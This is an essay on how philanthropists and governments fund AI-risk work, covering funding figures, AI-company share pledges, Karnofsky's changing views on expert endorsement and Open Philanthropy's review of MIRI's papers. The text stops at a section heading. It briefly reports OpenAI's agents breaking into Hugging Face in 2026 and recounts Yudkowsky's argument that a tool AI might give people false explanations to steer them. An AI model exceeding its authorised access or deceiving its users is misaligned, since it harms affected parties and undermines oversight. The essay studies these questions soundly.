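# Expert endorsement and the funding of AI risk work: how donors and governments weigh the evidence

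## Who pays for work on AI risk, and what evidence they can ask for

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Global catastrophic risk is a wider term that covers serious worldwide harm, whether or not humanity recovers. People who take existential risk seriously mostly worry that systems more capable than their makers will pursue goals nobody intended and resist correction, or that somebody will use such systems to build weapons or seize power permanently. A small field tries to prevent this. Some of its members try to make AI systems do what people want (alignment) or to contain systems that do not (control). Others test new models for dangerous abilities, draft policy or train newcomers. AI companies fund part of this work in-house. Philanthropists and, since about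 2023, governments fund the rest, and these outside funders need some reason to think that their money does any good.

Evidence that grants reduce AI risk is hard to get. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It also supported late-stage trials of a malaria vaccine, in which researchers could compare how many children fell ill with and without the vaccine. By contrast, AI has never caused human extinction, so there is no past rate that a grant could lower. Proof that the work had failed would come too late for anyone to learn from it, and even if the world reaches 2050 intact, a donor cannot tell whether the grants helped, whether something else did, or whether the danger was never real.

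Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) shows this difference. Among the organisation's biggest wins, Alexander Berger counts more than 100,000 lives saved in global health and more than 3 billion animals with better lives in farm animal welfare. For AI safety, he writes that the grants "jumpstarted the field" and supported people who went on to define it. That may well be right, but it is a claim about people and organisations, and nobody has a figure for how much risk they removed.

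Donors who fund the work anyway usually reason from expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $10 million spent on bed nets would save 2,000 lives, and that the same sum spent on AI safety would have a one in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive. The AI safety grant would save 8,000 lives in expectation, four times as many as the bed nets, although it would almost certainly save nobody. If the chance were one in ten million, the expected figure would fall to 800, and the bed nets would save more lives in expectation. No experiment can tell those two probabilities apart, so the choice between the grants depends on a probability that somebody has to estimate by judgement.

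The other major idea is neglectedness, meaning how little money and attention a problem receives relative to its size. Early money in a neglected field tends to achieve more because the best opportunities are still unfunded. Tuna has given a reason to expect AI safety to stay short of money. Companies have strong incentives to make AI powerful, she argues, but "there aren't comparable incentives" to deploy it safely, as quoted in Observer. Neglect alone is weak evidence for funding a problem, because competent people may have looked at it and seen nothing useful to do.

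### The funders

The table covers only giving for AI risk, to the extent that anyone has separated it from other giving. Every figure in the 2026 column is a forecast, a plan or an assumption.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | about $400 million | about $1 billion | Outside forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | over $60 million | about $350 million | Outside forecast: the first half-year, doubled |
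| OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI | none identified | about $250 million | Outside forecast: a guessed share of the foundation's total |
| Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $35 million | $20–40 million | The fund's own plan |
| UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models | about £66 million | about £66 million | Assumes an unchanged annual budget |
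| Canadian AI Safety Institute | about C$10 million | about C$10 million | Average of a five-year budget of C$50 million |

Adding the rows would not give an accurate total. Funders sometimes give through one another, so the same dollar can appear twice, and the government figures are budgets that cover the institutes' own staff and testing as well as grants.

Totals for a single funder also differ a good deal between sources, mostly because they count different things. Coefficient Giving gave over $1 billion in 2025 across all causes, including malaria and chicken welfare. The published 2025 grants of its AI fund and a second fund for catastrophic risks add up to about $400 million, which includes policy and training as well as research but leaves out any grants it has not published. For technical AI safety research alone, it gave $157 million, up from $46 million in 2024.

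There is some reason to doubt its forecast for 2026. Berger warned in March that AI giving might not rise dramatically this year, because his staff could spend their time starting new organisations that would absorb money later. But Observer reported a commitment of up to $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit for alignment research, which is about as large as the whole technical programme of 2025. The grant may total less than $160 million, and commitments can take years to pay out, so total commitments can be much higher than total payments.

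The OpenAI Foundation shows the same problem more starkly. Its tax filing, obtained by the New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), records about $41 million in grants to over 200 organisations in 2025, while counts limited to AI safety put its total for that year at zero. Its giving sped up in 2026. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same reporting, reports that it approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out some hundreds of millions, again for all causes. The $250 million in the table is a guess at the part that will go to AI safety. It is separate from the $250 million that the foundation set aside in May 2026 to study AI's effects on jobs and the economy, according to La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026).

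### Money from AI company shares

All of these sums are small next to the charitable wealth that the AI companies have created on paper. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, priced its shares at $83 for its stock market listing on 18 November 2026, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. The pledges attached to those shares, which Canelakes (2026) reviews in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, differ a lot in how firm they are.

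The firmest source of money is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a company wholly owned by Anthropic, which has given it 5% of its shares. The stake was worth about $74 billion on 23 November, when the shares closed at $87.64. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may contribute another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Employees have separately pledged shares worth about $23 billion, and the company's matching gifts would add roughly $53 billion; both figures are press estimates at $95 a share. At the listing price, the fund, pledges and match total about $136 billion.

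The seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. At the listing price that is $112 billion, which would bring the total to around $248 billion. As Canelakes points out, however, Anthropic's filing with the regulator describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders may have to hold their shares for up to a year. Older figures for the founders' pledges and the 5% fund are still in circulation. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, used the last private share price, a month before the listing. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, put the 5% fund at $100 billion, assuming that Anthropic would list at $2 trillion. These figures differ from those at the listing because they use different share prices, not because the pledges changed.

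The OpenAI Foundation held about $167 billion at the end of 2025, nearly all of it in OpenAI equity and rights to further shares, which made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. Its stake is probably worth more now. OpenAI has been trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Denar's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*, a Macedonian digest of press reports. At that valuation, the foundation's 26% stake would be worth about $325 billion before any dilution from new share issues. By comparison, Good Ventures, the foundation that holds Moskovitz and Tuna's charitable money, has about $10 billion.

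No one knows how much of this will go to AI risk. Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American giving, but Stan (2026) noted in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this projection depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing. One per cent of that sum would equal what Coefficient Giving is thought to have spent on AI safety in 2025, but the donors have not promised even that much. Anthropic keeps its own safety research inside the company and gives the labour market as its example of what the new fund might address. The OpenAI Foundation lists "AI Resilience" among its priority programmes, alongside curing diseases. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, the Associated Press reported in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. There is also a worry about whether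 groups that scrutinise AI companies can safely depend on money from those companies. Many people who have never assessed an AI safety grant may soon have to, and they will need to decide what evidence to rely on.

### What a funder can go on

Expert endorsement, a favourable judgement by people with recognised relevant expertise, is the easiest evidence to collect. It can be public, such as a signature on an open letter, or private, such as a confidential referee's report. A donor can defer to the experts, adopting their conclusion because they hold it, or can treat the endorsement as one consideration and still ask for their reasons.

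A track record is more concrete evidence, but it builds up slowly in this field. In 2019 Coefficient Giving made a first grant of $250,000 to what became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a training programme that was then a side project of some students associated with Stanford. Its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. Coefficient Giving says the programme now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 scholars, and MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. If that count is reliable, I think it is good evidence that MATS can find and place people, but much weaker evidence that the placements have made anyone safer.

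Outside events sometimes provide a better test. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which, according to Stan, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. A funder can fairly count it as a success that a group it funded was ready for a real incident, but this is far from showing that the grant lowered the risk of extinction.

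A funder can also study the arguments itself, by paying staff to work out how likely a catastrophe is and what might prevent it. Coefficient Giving did this for years, and in 2025 lost several of its longest-serving AI strategists, including Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith. Berger, who is not hostile to such research, commented on their departure that there is a large gap between a good theoretical paper and an actual funding plan. A funder can be right about the danger and still not know which applicants to pay.

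Tallinn's fund asks several evaluators how much they value each application and combines their answers. This limits the damage from one evaluator's blind spot, but it doesn't help much if they all share it.

Within a year or two, funders can see whose forecasts of the speed of AI progress were right, though nobody can score a forecast of extinction. Berger admits that people who expected very capable AI soon have predicted the past year better than he did. He adds that specialists in the field have lately beaten superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events in general, on the rate of AI progress. This is a reason to listen to those specialists about speed, but it gives them no particular authority on whether a given research programme will work.

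Last, a funder can estimate cost-effectiveness by comparing the expected good per dollar of a grant with that of other uses of the money. Coefficient Giving has historically tried to spend so that an extra dollar does about equal good in each of its funds, and it funds grants that clear a minimum, called the funding bar. For AI risk, the estimate has to include probabilities like those in the bed net example. These probabilities depend on the other kinds of evidence, so errors in that evidence carry over into the estimate. Writing the numbers down at least lets critics see which one to dispute.

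Much of the confusion about expert endorsement comes from failing to distinguish three things an expert might endorse: that the problem is real, that an approach to it is promising, and that a particular grantee is good. For example, in May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, signed a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. But he did not sign an open letter that another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, had published two months earlier, asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He explained that if people in America stopped, people in China would not.

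A donor in the summer of 2023 might have received an application from a group campaigning for a pause. Hinton had endorsed concern about the problem but had doubts about that approach. His signature was no evidence either way about the group itself, since the statement did not assess any organisation. To judge the group, the donor would have had to ask him or somebody who had watched it work.

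## The case for waiting until experts endorse the work

Holden Karnofsky made the best-documented case for withholding money until experts approve, and later changed his mind. In 2007 he and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors based on evidence of their results. That year he also met supporters of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The small nonprofit, whose best-known thinker was Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued that a machine much more intelligent than people would wipe out humanity unless its makers took great care over its goals. GiveWell's project for riskier giving became Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which Karnofsky led for many years.

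In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor. When Karnofsky (2011) interviewed the institute's staff the following February, he told them that his own intuitions about their approach hardly mattered, because he knew so little about AI research. He could, however, observe how better-informed people behaved. The famous ones mostly ignored the institute, and the best-placed people he knew personally disagreed with it for much the same reasons he did.

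### The argument from missing endorsements

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, described the reasoning behind this. It comes to four steps:

1. The more important a topic is, the more likely it is that some community has deep expertise in it and credentials to show for it.
2. The people with relevant expertise in AI did not endorse the Singularity Institute.
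3. The best explanation is that they had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to engage.
4. A donor who cannot judge the arguments should therefore hold back.

For most topics, donors can find relevant experts, and a lack of support from those experts is evidence against the work. A donor who wants to know whether a vaccine works can find immunologists, and if none of them supports it, they probably have a reason.

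The Singularity Institute did have prominent supporters, so the claim that it lacked endorsements needed some checking. The investor Peter Thiel had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 that it raised over the previous year. Jaan Tallinn had spent several days in the Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal and had found nobody. Karnofsky wanted to talk to Tallinn, but he gave Thiel's donation little weight. Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that he had seen no public statement in which Thiel agreed with the institute's specific views, and that Thiel seemed from his talks to disagree with them. Thiel may just have liked the institute's annual conference, and a donation is a poor guide to what the donor believes.

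Waiting for endorsement makes sense for a donor without technical training, who will meet many confident people with alarming theories, most of them wrong, and will often be unable to find the mistake. Karnofsky tried the arguments for focusing on existential risk on his friends, who tended to find them "crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly." If he had funded every such argument, he would have funded many cranks and had no trial results to reveal his mistakes. Endorsement was one of the few outside checks available, and he thought a group making such large claims should be able to win over impressive people if it argued them well.

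The size of the stakes could not replace that check either. Many of the institute's supporters told him that even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify a donation. He called this a form of Pascal's Mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger promises so vast a reward that the victim pays despite not believing the story. He didn't object to low probabilities as such, and said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the numbers. But he rejected a case for giving that rested on a probability nobody could support. The institute's own staff agreed with him on this. Nick Beckstead, who later worked at Open Philanthropy, gave the best reply in the comments on the 2010 post. Beckstead argued that someone can be unsure of a probability and still be confident that it exceeds, say, one in a million, and that ignoring a risk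 is also a choice.

The weakest step is treating experts' silence as a refutation. Suppose, for illustration, that a donor thinks the institute's argument has a 50% chance of being sound, and that experts who have examined it will fail to endorse it 90% of the time if it is unsound and 10% of the time if it is sound. If experts have examined the argument, their silence should lower the donor's estimate to 10%. If they have never looked at it, they will be silent either way, and the estimate should stay at 50%. If the donor thinks there is an even chance that they have looked, the estimate should fall to about 37%. The donor therefore needs to know whether any experts have read the argument, and in 2011 Karnofsky was guessing about that.

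He had other reasons to refuse, and they still look sound. The institute had published little, and in 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, over a fifth of that year's budget. Its new executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, conceded a good deal of this. He wrote in the comments under the 2012 post that before September 2011 the institute had no strategic plan and did almost no detailed tracking of what its major projects cost. He had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate when he was an intern there in April 2011, so it is hard to fault an outside donor for declining to give.

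Donors also had fairly little to lose by waiting at that point. The institute told Karnofsky in the 2011 interview that it had no immediate plans for more funding. For donors determined to reduce existential risk, he suggested a donor-advised fund, an account that would hold their money until better organisations came along. This would have kept the money available for the problem but done nothing to create those organisations.

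### Tools and agents

By 2012 Karnofsky thought he might know the experts' unstated objection. He illustrated it with Google Maps, which compares possible routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. Google Maps doesn't drive the car, so the user can follow the route, change the settings or ignore the advice.

Karnofsky compared two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given a set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows it to the user, along with its likely outcomes and the other options that scored well. He argued that programmers can separate the calculation from the execution in nearly all existing software, so they could probably leave out the execution in a system far more intelligent than people. Such a tool would have no reason to trick anybody, since its instructions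 would not tell it to bring about a result in the world.

If Karnofsky was right, the institute was making things worse. The institute wanted to design a goal that would be safe to give to an all-powerful agent. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the design, because nobody could test it before switching the agent on. An AI built as a tool instead of an agent would let people experiment first. It might also help them so much in designing safe goals that the institute's existing theory would become useless.

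Karnofsky had already tried the idea on Tallinn. In the phone call and emails that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited for publication, Tallinn thanked him for a scenario he hadn't considered, but objected that a tool would be unstable. Somebody could write a trivial program that repeatedly asked the tool which data to send over the internet to reach some goal, and then sent it. Together, the program and the tool would be an agent. Karnofsky agreed that such a tool would be enormously dangerous, but he worried more about a person using it to take over the world. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was also on the call. He suspected that the institute's notions of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they might not apply to what actually happened.

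In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky disputed that AI tools would be safe. He argued that a system that explains its plans has to choose among explanations, and if it chooses the one that leads to the best outcome, it may give people a false explanation to get them to follow its recommendation. He added that plenty of software acts without asking, from trading programs to the systems that adjust a car's fuel mix.

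His more damaging point was that the experts had not proposed tools as the obvious solution. Neither John McCarthy nor Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research, had done so, and the leading textbook covered the risks in three and a half pages without mentioning the idea. Other thinkers considered other solutions obvious, such as merging people with machines, but they disagreed with one another. If computer scientists had been silently relying on the tool argument, somebody would probably have written it down.

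This left open the possibility that they had some other refutation. Yudkowsky was also defending his own employer, though anybody could have checked his list. Karnofsky later said he changed his mind partly because AI researchers weren't making the tool argument, but he dated that to the discussion of a book published in 2014. He has written that it doesn't feel to him as though he could easily have changed his mind sooner. On this point he probably could have, since Yudkowsky had told him this in June 2012.

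The technology didn't favour tools either. By 2016 Karnofsky thought that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, might make agents easier to build than tools. He also thought that deep learning made it extremely hard to see how a system reached its answers. Companies have since deliberately built agents, including the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

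### What changed between 2013 and 2015

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and started meeting people who worked in machine learning. He gathered from them that most of their colleagues were uninterested in the institute's topics, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have any concrete reason for dismissing the risks. This undermined the inference that experts were silent because they had refuted the arguments, since people cannot have refuted an argument they've never considered. The evidence was only secondhand, from friends describing their colleagues, but it bore directly on the question he had been guessing about.

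In January 2014 Karnofsky's team began a short investigation. They published notes from conversations with three senior computer scientists: Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State. By June he guessed that the field's inaction was not based on justified confidence.

The biggest shock was the reception of *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The book argued that AI might pass quickly from human level to far beyond it, and might then pursue goals that led to human extinction. Karnofsky had skimmed it before its release and thought its message was very similar to what MIRI had been saying without much success, only clearer and more careful. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore it or pan it. Instead it drew a great deal of positive attention. Friends in the field told him that many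 of its points were new to their colleagues, which was further evidence that the silence had come from unfamiliarity. He also read the criticisms, including some by AI researchers, and did not find them compelling.

Russell, who co-wrote the leading AI textbook, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem". This undermined the claim that no relevant expert endorsed the institute's concerns, but it was not evidence that the institute's approach was sound or that the institute was competent.

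If Bostrom's book succeeded with much the same argument that had failed when MIRI made it, the difference may have come from the clearer writing or from Bostrom's standing. To the extent that it was his standing, experts had ignored MIRI for reasons unrelated to the quality of its case, which supports Karnofsky's change of mind. But their later approval would then be weaker evidence too, because some of it would be a response to who was making the argument.

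In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded, held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico. Open Philanthropy had paused its investigation to wait for the conference, and sent Howie Lempel and Jacob Steinhardt. The participants included Russell, the presidents of two major AI associations, Elon Musk and people from Google DeepMind. According to MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), its representative had expected to hear objections to the idea that superintelligent machines posed a serious risk, but instead found "a rapidly-formed consensus" that many challenges lay ahead. MIRI had an interest in describing the conference that way, but Karnofsky drew a similar conclusion from the reports he received. If AI researchers had a decisive but unpublished objection, someone should have raised it there.

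An open letter followed, along with $10 million from Musk for research. Karnofsky considered the letter too broad to be a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments, and thought it showed only that he had been wrong to guess that strong hidden counterarguments existed. In March 2015 Open Philanthropy took the letter as fairly clear evidence that a wide variety of people with relevant expertise saw real risks and thought useful preparatory research could begin.

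The Puerto Rico conference was less independent of the earlier evidence than it looks, because Open Philanthropy had already spoken to three of the attendees, Mitchell, Russell and Dietterich. Researchers who thought the subject silly also had less reason to attend, so a friendly meeting couldn't show that most AI researchers were worried. It was better evidence that the field had no refutation that outsiders hadn't heard, because one that everyone in the field knew would probably have come up.

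By then Karnofsky had begun to worry that the events that had convinced him might also have convinced other donors, so that the problem was no longer neglected. Donors who wait for experts often face this problem, because expert approval tends to attract money from others. Karnofsky eventually decided that there was still plenty to do, and Open Philanthropy helped fund the grant competition that followed the conference.

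### If nobody is the expert

Karnofsky came to believe that no mainstream field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI. These risks combined technical and social questions, did not correspond to any recognisable near-term problem, and didn't belong naturally to any branch of computer science. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about them than Bostrom or the relevant staff at MIRI. This contradicted the assumption that had started the argument, that an important topic will have experts.

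Anyone whose theory the experts reject could say that the experts are in the wrong field. Karnofsky's claim is different, at least in part, because he could investigate it and did. A physicist who has never heard of a particular perpetual motion machine can still quickly explain why it won't work. Karnofsky's contacts reported that AI researchers lacked interest in the risk, but they reported no comparable reason for dismissing it. Earlier remarks by Karnofsky also suggested that computer science might not settle the matter. *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* quotes him as saying that his disagreements with Tallinn had more to do with philosophy, and with intuitions about how people would use AI, than with programming.

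His finding justified giving less weight to silence but not to objections, and Open Philanthropy at one point came close to discounting objections too. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2015), it admitted that it didn't know whether the people who signed the open letter supported research on losing control of AI. If they did, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they didn't, signing without a disclaimer suggested that they had not engaged with the question, which was also a reason for concern. Evidence that supports concern whatever the signatories meant cannot help a donor decide between the two views.

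The reasoning has some substance, because a good rebuttal would still have counted against the risk. The report recommended an online discussion of Bostrom's book on Edge.org as broadly representative of the sceptics' arguments, and called such discussions unconvincing. But the reasoning depends heavily on whether the funder can recognise a good rebuttal, and in 2011 Karnofsky had said he knew too little to judge. By 2015 he had learned more about machine learning, and Open Philanthropy had two technical advisers: Amodei, then a researcher at Baidu, and Steinhardt, a doctoral student at Stanford. That helped somewhat, but it was much less to rely on than the community of qualified experts he had once wanted to hear from.

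Even if there are no experts on AI risk, Karnofsky had a reason to give Russell's agreement so much weight, because he was asking only whether AI researchers had a standard refutation of the argument. A professor of AI should know that, even if he has no special ability to estimate the chance of extinction. A few well-placed people are enough to answer the question, provided that they would know of a refutation and would say so. One distinguished supporter is much weaker evidence that the argument is true. Karnofsky himself linked to the example of Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who spent years promoting vitamin C well beyond what the evidence supported.

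He drew wider lessons from the episode, and these are riskier. He became less inclined to treat missing endorsements as evidence against an argument, and required less proof before concluding that an unpopular idea had met with indifference rather than good counterarguments. He also decided to give more weight to ideas that attracted serious attention among effective altruists, a community that tries to do as much good as possible, because he believed they had thought longest about such unusual topics. But people who spend years thinking about extinction from AI are mostly people who found the idea plausible to begin with. As an important safeguard, he remained unwilling to bet on any idea he hadn't investigated thoroughly.

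The revised view correctly explained why computer scientists had been silent about AI risk. But a donor who applied it to a field that had examined an idea and given reasons against it would be using it as an excuse to ignore sceptics. The view was also irrelevant to whether MIRI deserved a grant, a question Open Philanthropy later put to outside reviewers, who read MIRI's papers.

### The same premise in 2026

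When Karnofsky wrote that no field held the relevant expertise, AI safety was so small that MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute each had an annual budget of about $1 million. MIRI reported in 2015 that the leading scientific society in AI had just hosted its first workshop on safety and ethics, and that two large AI conferences would hold safety sessions for the first time. By 2025 outside funders were putting hundreds of millions of dollars a year into the field. Karnofsky's premise is now out of date for questions such as whether a proposed test measures anything useful, because a donor can ask people who run such tests for a living.

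The case for waiting is stronger on the question of how likely a catastrophe is and what would prevent it. Open Philanthropy spent years building its own expertise on this. Its staff wrote long reports on when very capable AI might arrive and whether it might seek power, and for one report on economic growth it also published reviews by economists, some of them sceptical. When it collected these writings in 2024, it said that it had no institutional view on AI and that its staff and grantees often disagreed. A field can have many researchers, good conferences and a large literature and still be unable to settle its central question.

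The growth of the field also revives part of the case for waiting. In 2011 a donor could learn very little from computer scientists' silence, because few of them had looked into the subject. If several safety researchers read a new proposal today and decline to support it, they have probably seen something wrong with it, and the donor should find out what before paying. Their agreement that AI could cause extinction is weaker evidence than it seems, since many of them entered the field because they already believed it. And somebody with a strange but correct idea may still struggle to get specialists to listen, much as the Singularity Institute once did. Karnofsky needed about two years to learn that the silent computer scientists had no refutation, but a donor today can ask several people who have worked on the subject.

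## A test of expert review: the MIRI grants of 2016 and 2017

In 2011 Karnofsky could only guess whether computer scientists had read MIRI's arguments. In 2016 his organisation, Open Philanthropy, recruited some to review MIRI's research while it was considering a large grant to the institute, whose work both its own staff and other effective altruists had found hard to assess. Open Philanthropy later published many of the reviews, and MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, published the forecasts he had made of them, so outsiders can check fairly closely what a donor could learn from the exercise.

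MIRI had changed since Karnofsky first turned it down. In 2013 it moved from publicising AI risk to mathematical research, mainly on an agenda called Agent Foundations. Its researchers wanted a theory of how an ideally reliable machine would reason, because they doubted anyone could make a very capable AI safe without one.

Much of this work was about logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical facts that nobody has time to compute. One reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) gave the example of a digit of pi too far along for anyone to know. Under traditional probability theory, the chance that the digit is a 7 is either zero or one, because the answer is a matter of calculation, but a sensible person would say one in ten. MIRI also worked on reflective reasoning,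 which a program would need to check a new version of itself before installing it. Gödel's incompleteness theorems make this difficult, because a sufficiently powerful and consistent logical system cannot prove its own consistency.

### How the review worked

Nick Beckstead, by then at Open Philanthropy, led the investigation and put different questions to two groups. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) reprints Beckstead's email explaining the plan. Outside computer scientists would leave AI risk aside and judge whether the arguments were reasonable and how novel, difficult and significant the results were. Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, would judge how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda and how much doing more work like this would help with AI risk.

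So the outsiders assessed MIRI's competence, while the advisers also assessed its approach. Nobody reviewed whether the problem was real, because Open Philanthropy had already decided that it was.

| Work | External reviewers | Internal reviewers | Soares's forecast of a "good" external verdict | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | 1 | 2 advisers | 10% | External reviewer impressed |
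| "Optimal Predictors", an unfinished draft | 2 | 2 advisers | 25% | Very mixed |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 2 | 2 advisers | 20% | Sound, but not very interesting |
| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | 2 | 2 advisers | 8% | Adds little, with gaps in the proofs |
| Logical induction, not yet written up | None | Christiano and Daniel Dewey | None given | Reviews not published |

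According to Open Philanthropy, the external reviewers were seven computer science professors and one graduate student, although its figures for each paper add up to only seven external reviews. Dewey, its programme officer for AI risk, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and spoke many times with MIRI's staff. Then he, Beckstead, Karnofsky and the advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

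The sample of five papers had some problems. MIRI proposed the papers, but Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to favour papers by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. This also avoided older papers on which Christiano might have collaborated. Soares thought a paper on a problem in game theory had a better than 40% chance of a good verdict, but it wasn't among the five. He also regarded "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" as one result, since he found neither particularly compelling without the other.

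Logical induction was the most serious omission. MIRI considered it more impressive than its older work, but it had not written up the result and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so no outsider reviewed it.

### What the reviewers found

Open Philanthropy summed up the reviewers' opinion of the work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive." After talking to its advisers, it compared the total reviewed output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would be substantially more productive. This was a poor result for an organization that had spent $1.65 million in 2015, although the comparison covered only the reviewed work.

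The paper on HOL, a logic that software can use to check proofs, was the main exception. Its external reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. The two external reviewers of "Asymptotic Convergence" disagreed widely about how hard that paper was. One wrote that any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive its main results "in a day or two." The other thought that an expert would need a couple of weeks, and a month or two to write a formally correct argument.

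The advisers generally did not believe that solving the Agent Foundations problems would be crucial for reducing AI risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are built with deep learning, so this concern looks well founded so far.

In the anonymised reviews, one adviser thought the HOL paper was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research". The adviser expected future AI systems to rely mostly on rules of thumb, and so thought a problem about machines that prove theorems would probably never arise. A donor who saw only the external review would have learned that the researchers were good at their work, but not that their approach might be irrelevant.

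### MIRI's objection

Soares had expected lukewarm reviews. As the table shows, he gave no paper more than a 25% chance of a good external verdict. If the four verdicts were independent, then by his figures there was about an even chance that none would be good. He thought a typical reviewer would accept the mathematics but not see why anybody wanted the result.

His explanation was that MIRI deliberately chose questions that fitted badly into established fields, for reasons that were hard to convey without long conversations. Yudkowsky went further in comments that Soares reprinted. He expected the techniques that eventually made AI safe to have very simple cores, and he expected a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem to think, "Oh I could have thought of that."

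If Soares was right, the poor reviews should not have changed a donor's mind much. To use invented numbers, a donor might think that MIRI's research is equally likely to be good or poor, and that an outside reviewer will be unimpressed by good research of this kind 80% of the time and by poor research 95% of the time. One unimpressed reviewer should lower the donor's estimate that the research is good from 50% to about 46%. An enthusiastic reviewer should instead raise it to 80%.

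His forecasts of poor reviews came true, but that doesn't show that his explanation was right. A group doing weak research might also expect poor reviews and blame the reviewers. His more specific predictions are a better test, and they had mixed success.

He predicted that reviewers of "Asymptotic Convergence" would complain that it ignored the usual simplifications in online learning, a branch of machine learning about making predictions one after another. An adviser made nearly the same complaint, and an external reviewer asked why the authors hadn't studied the simplest standard method. Soares replied that the paper contained an example on which that method fails. If he was right, the reviewer had missed something important, as MIRI had feared.

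But Soares had also said that he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. The same external reviewer found several problems in the proofs and concluded that the results could not be relied on as written, but suspected that considerable effort would fix the problems. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax" and pointed to clarifications that a colleague had posted.

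He was also wrong about the HOL paper. He expected most external reviewers not to understand it, and it received the best review of all. Open Philanthropy had particular difficulty finding a reviewer with the right background, but the one it found could see the paper's merits without being an insider. This weakens MIRI's general objection, though it also suggests that the choice of reviewer matters a great deal. An external reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" admitted being unable to judge how hard the result had been to reach, and the adviser whose review was published thought it "very possible" that they had misjudged the paper.

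Yudkowsky's argument is harder to test, because a reviewer would also think "I could have thought of that" about a trivial idea. It does show a weakness in one of the questions, which asked how long a graduate student would need to make comparable progress. The answer measures how difficult the work was, but an easy result can still be useful. Beckstead had invited Soares to suggest a better test, but Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw no compelling alternative.

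### Why MIRI got $500,000 anyway

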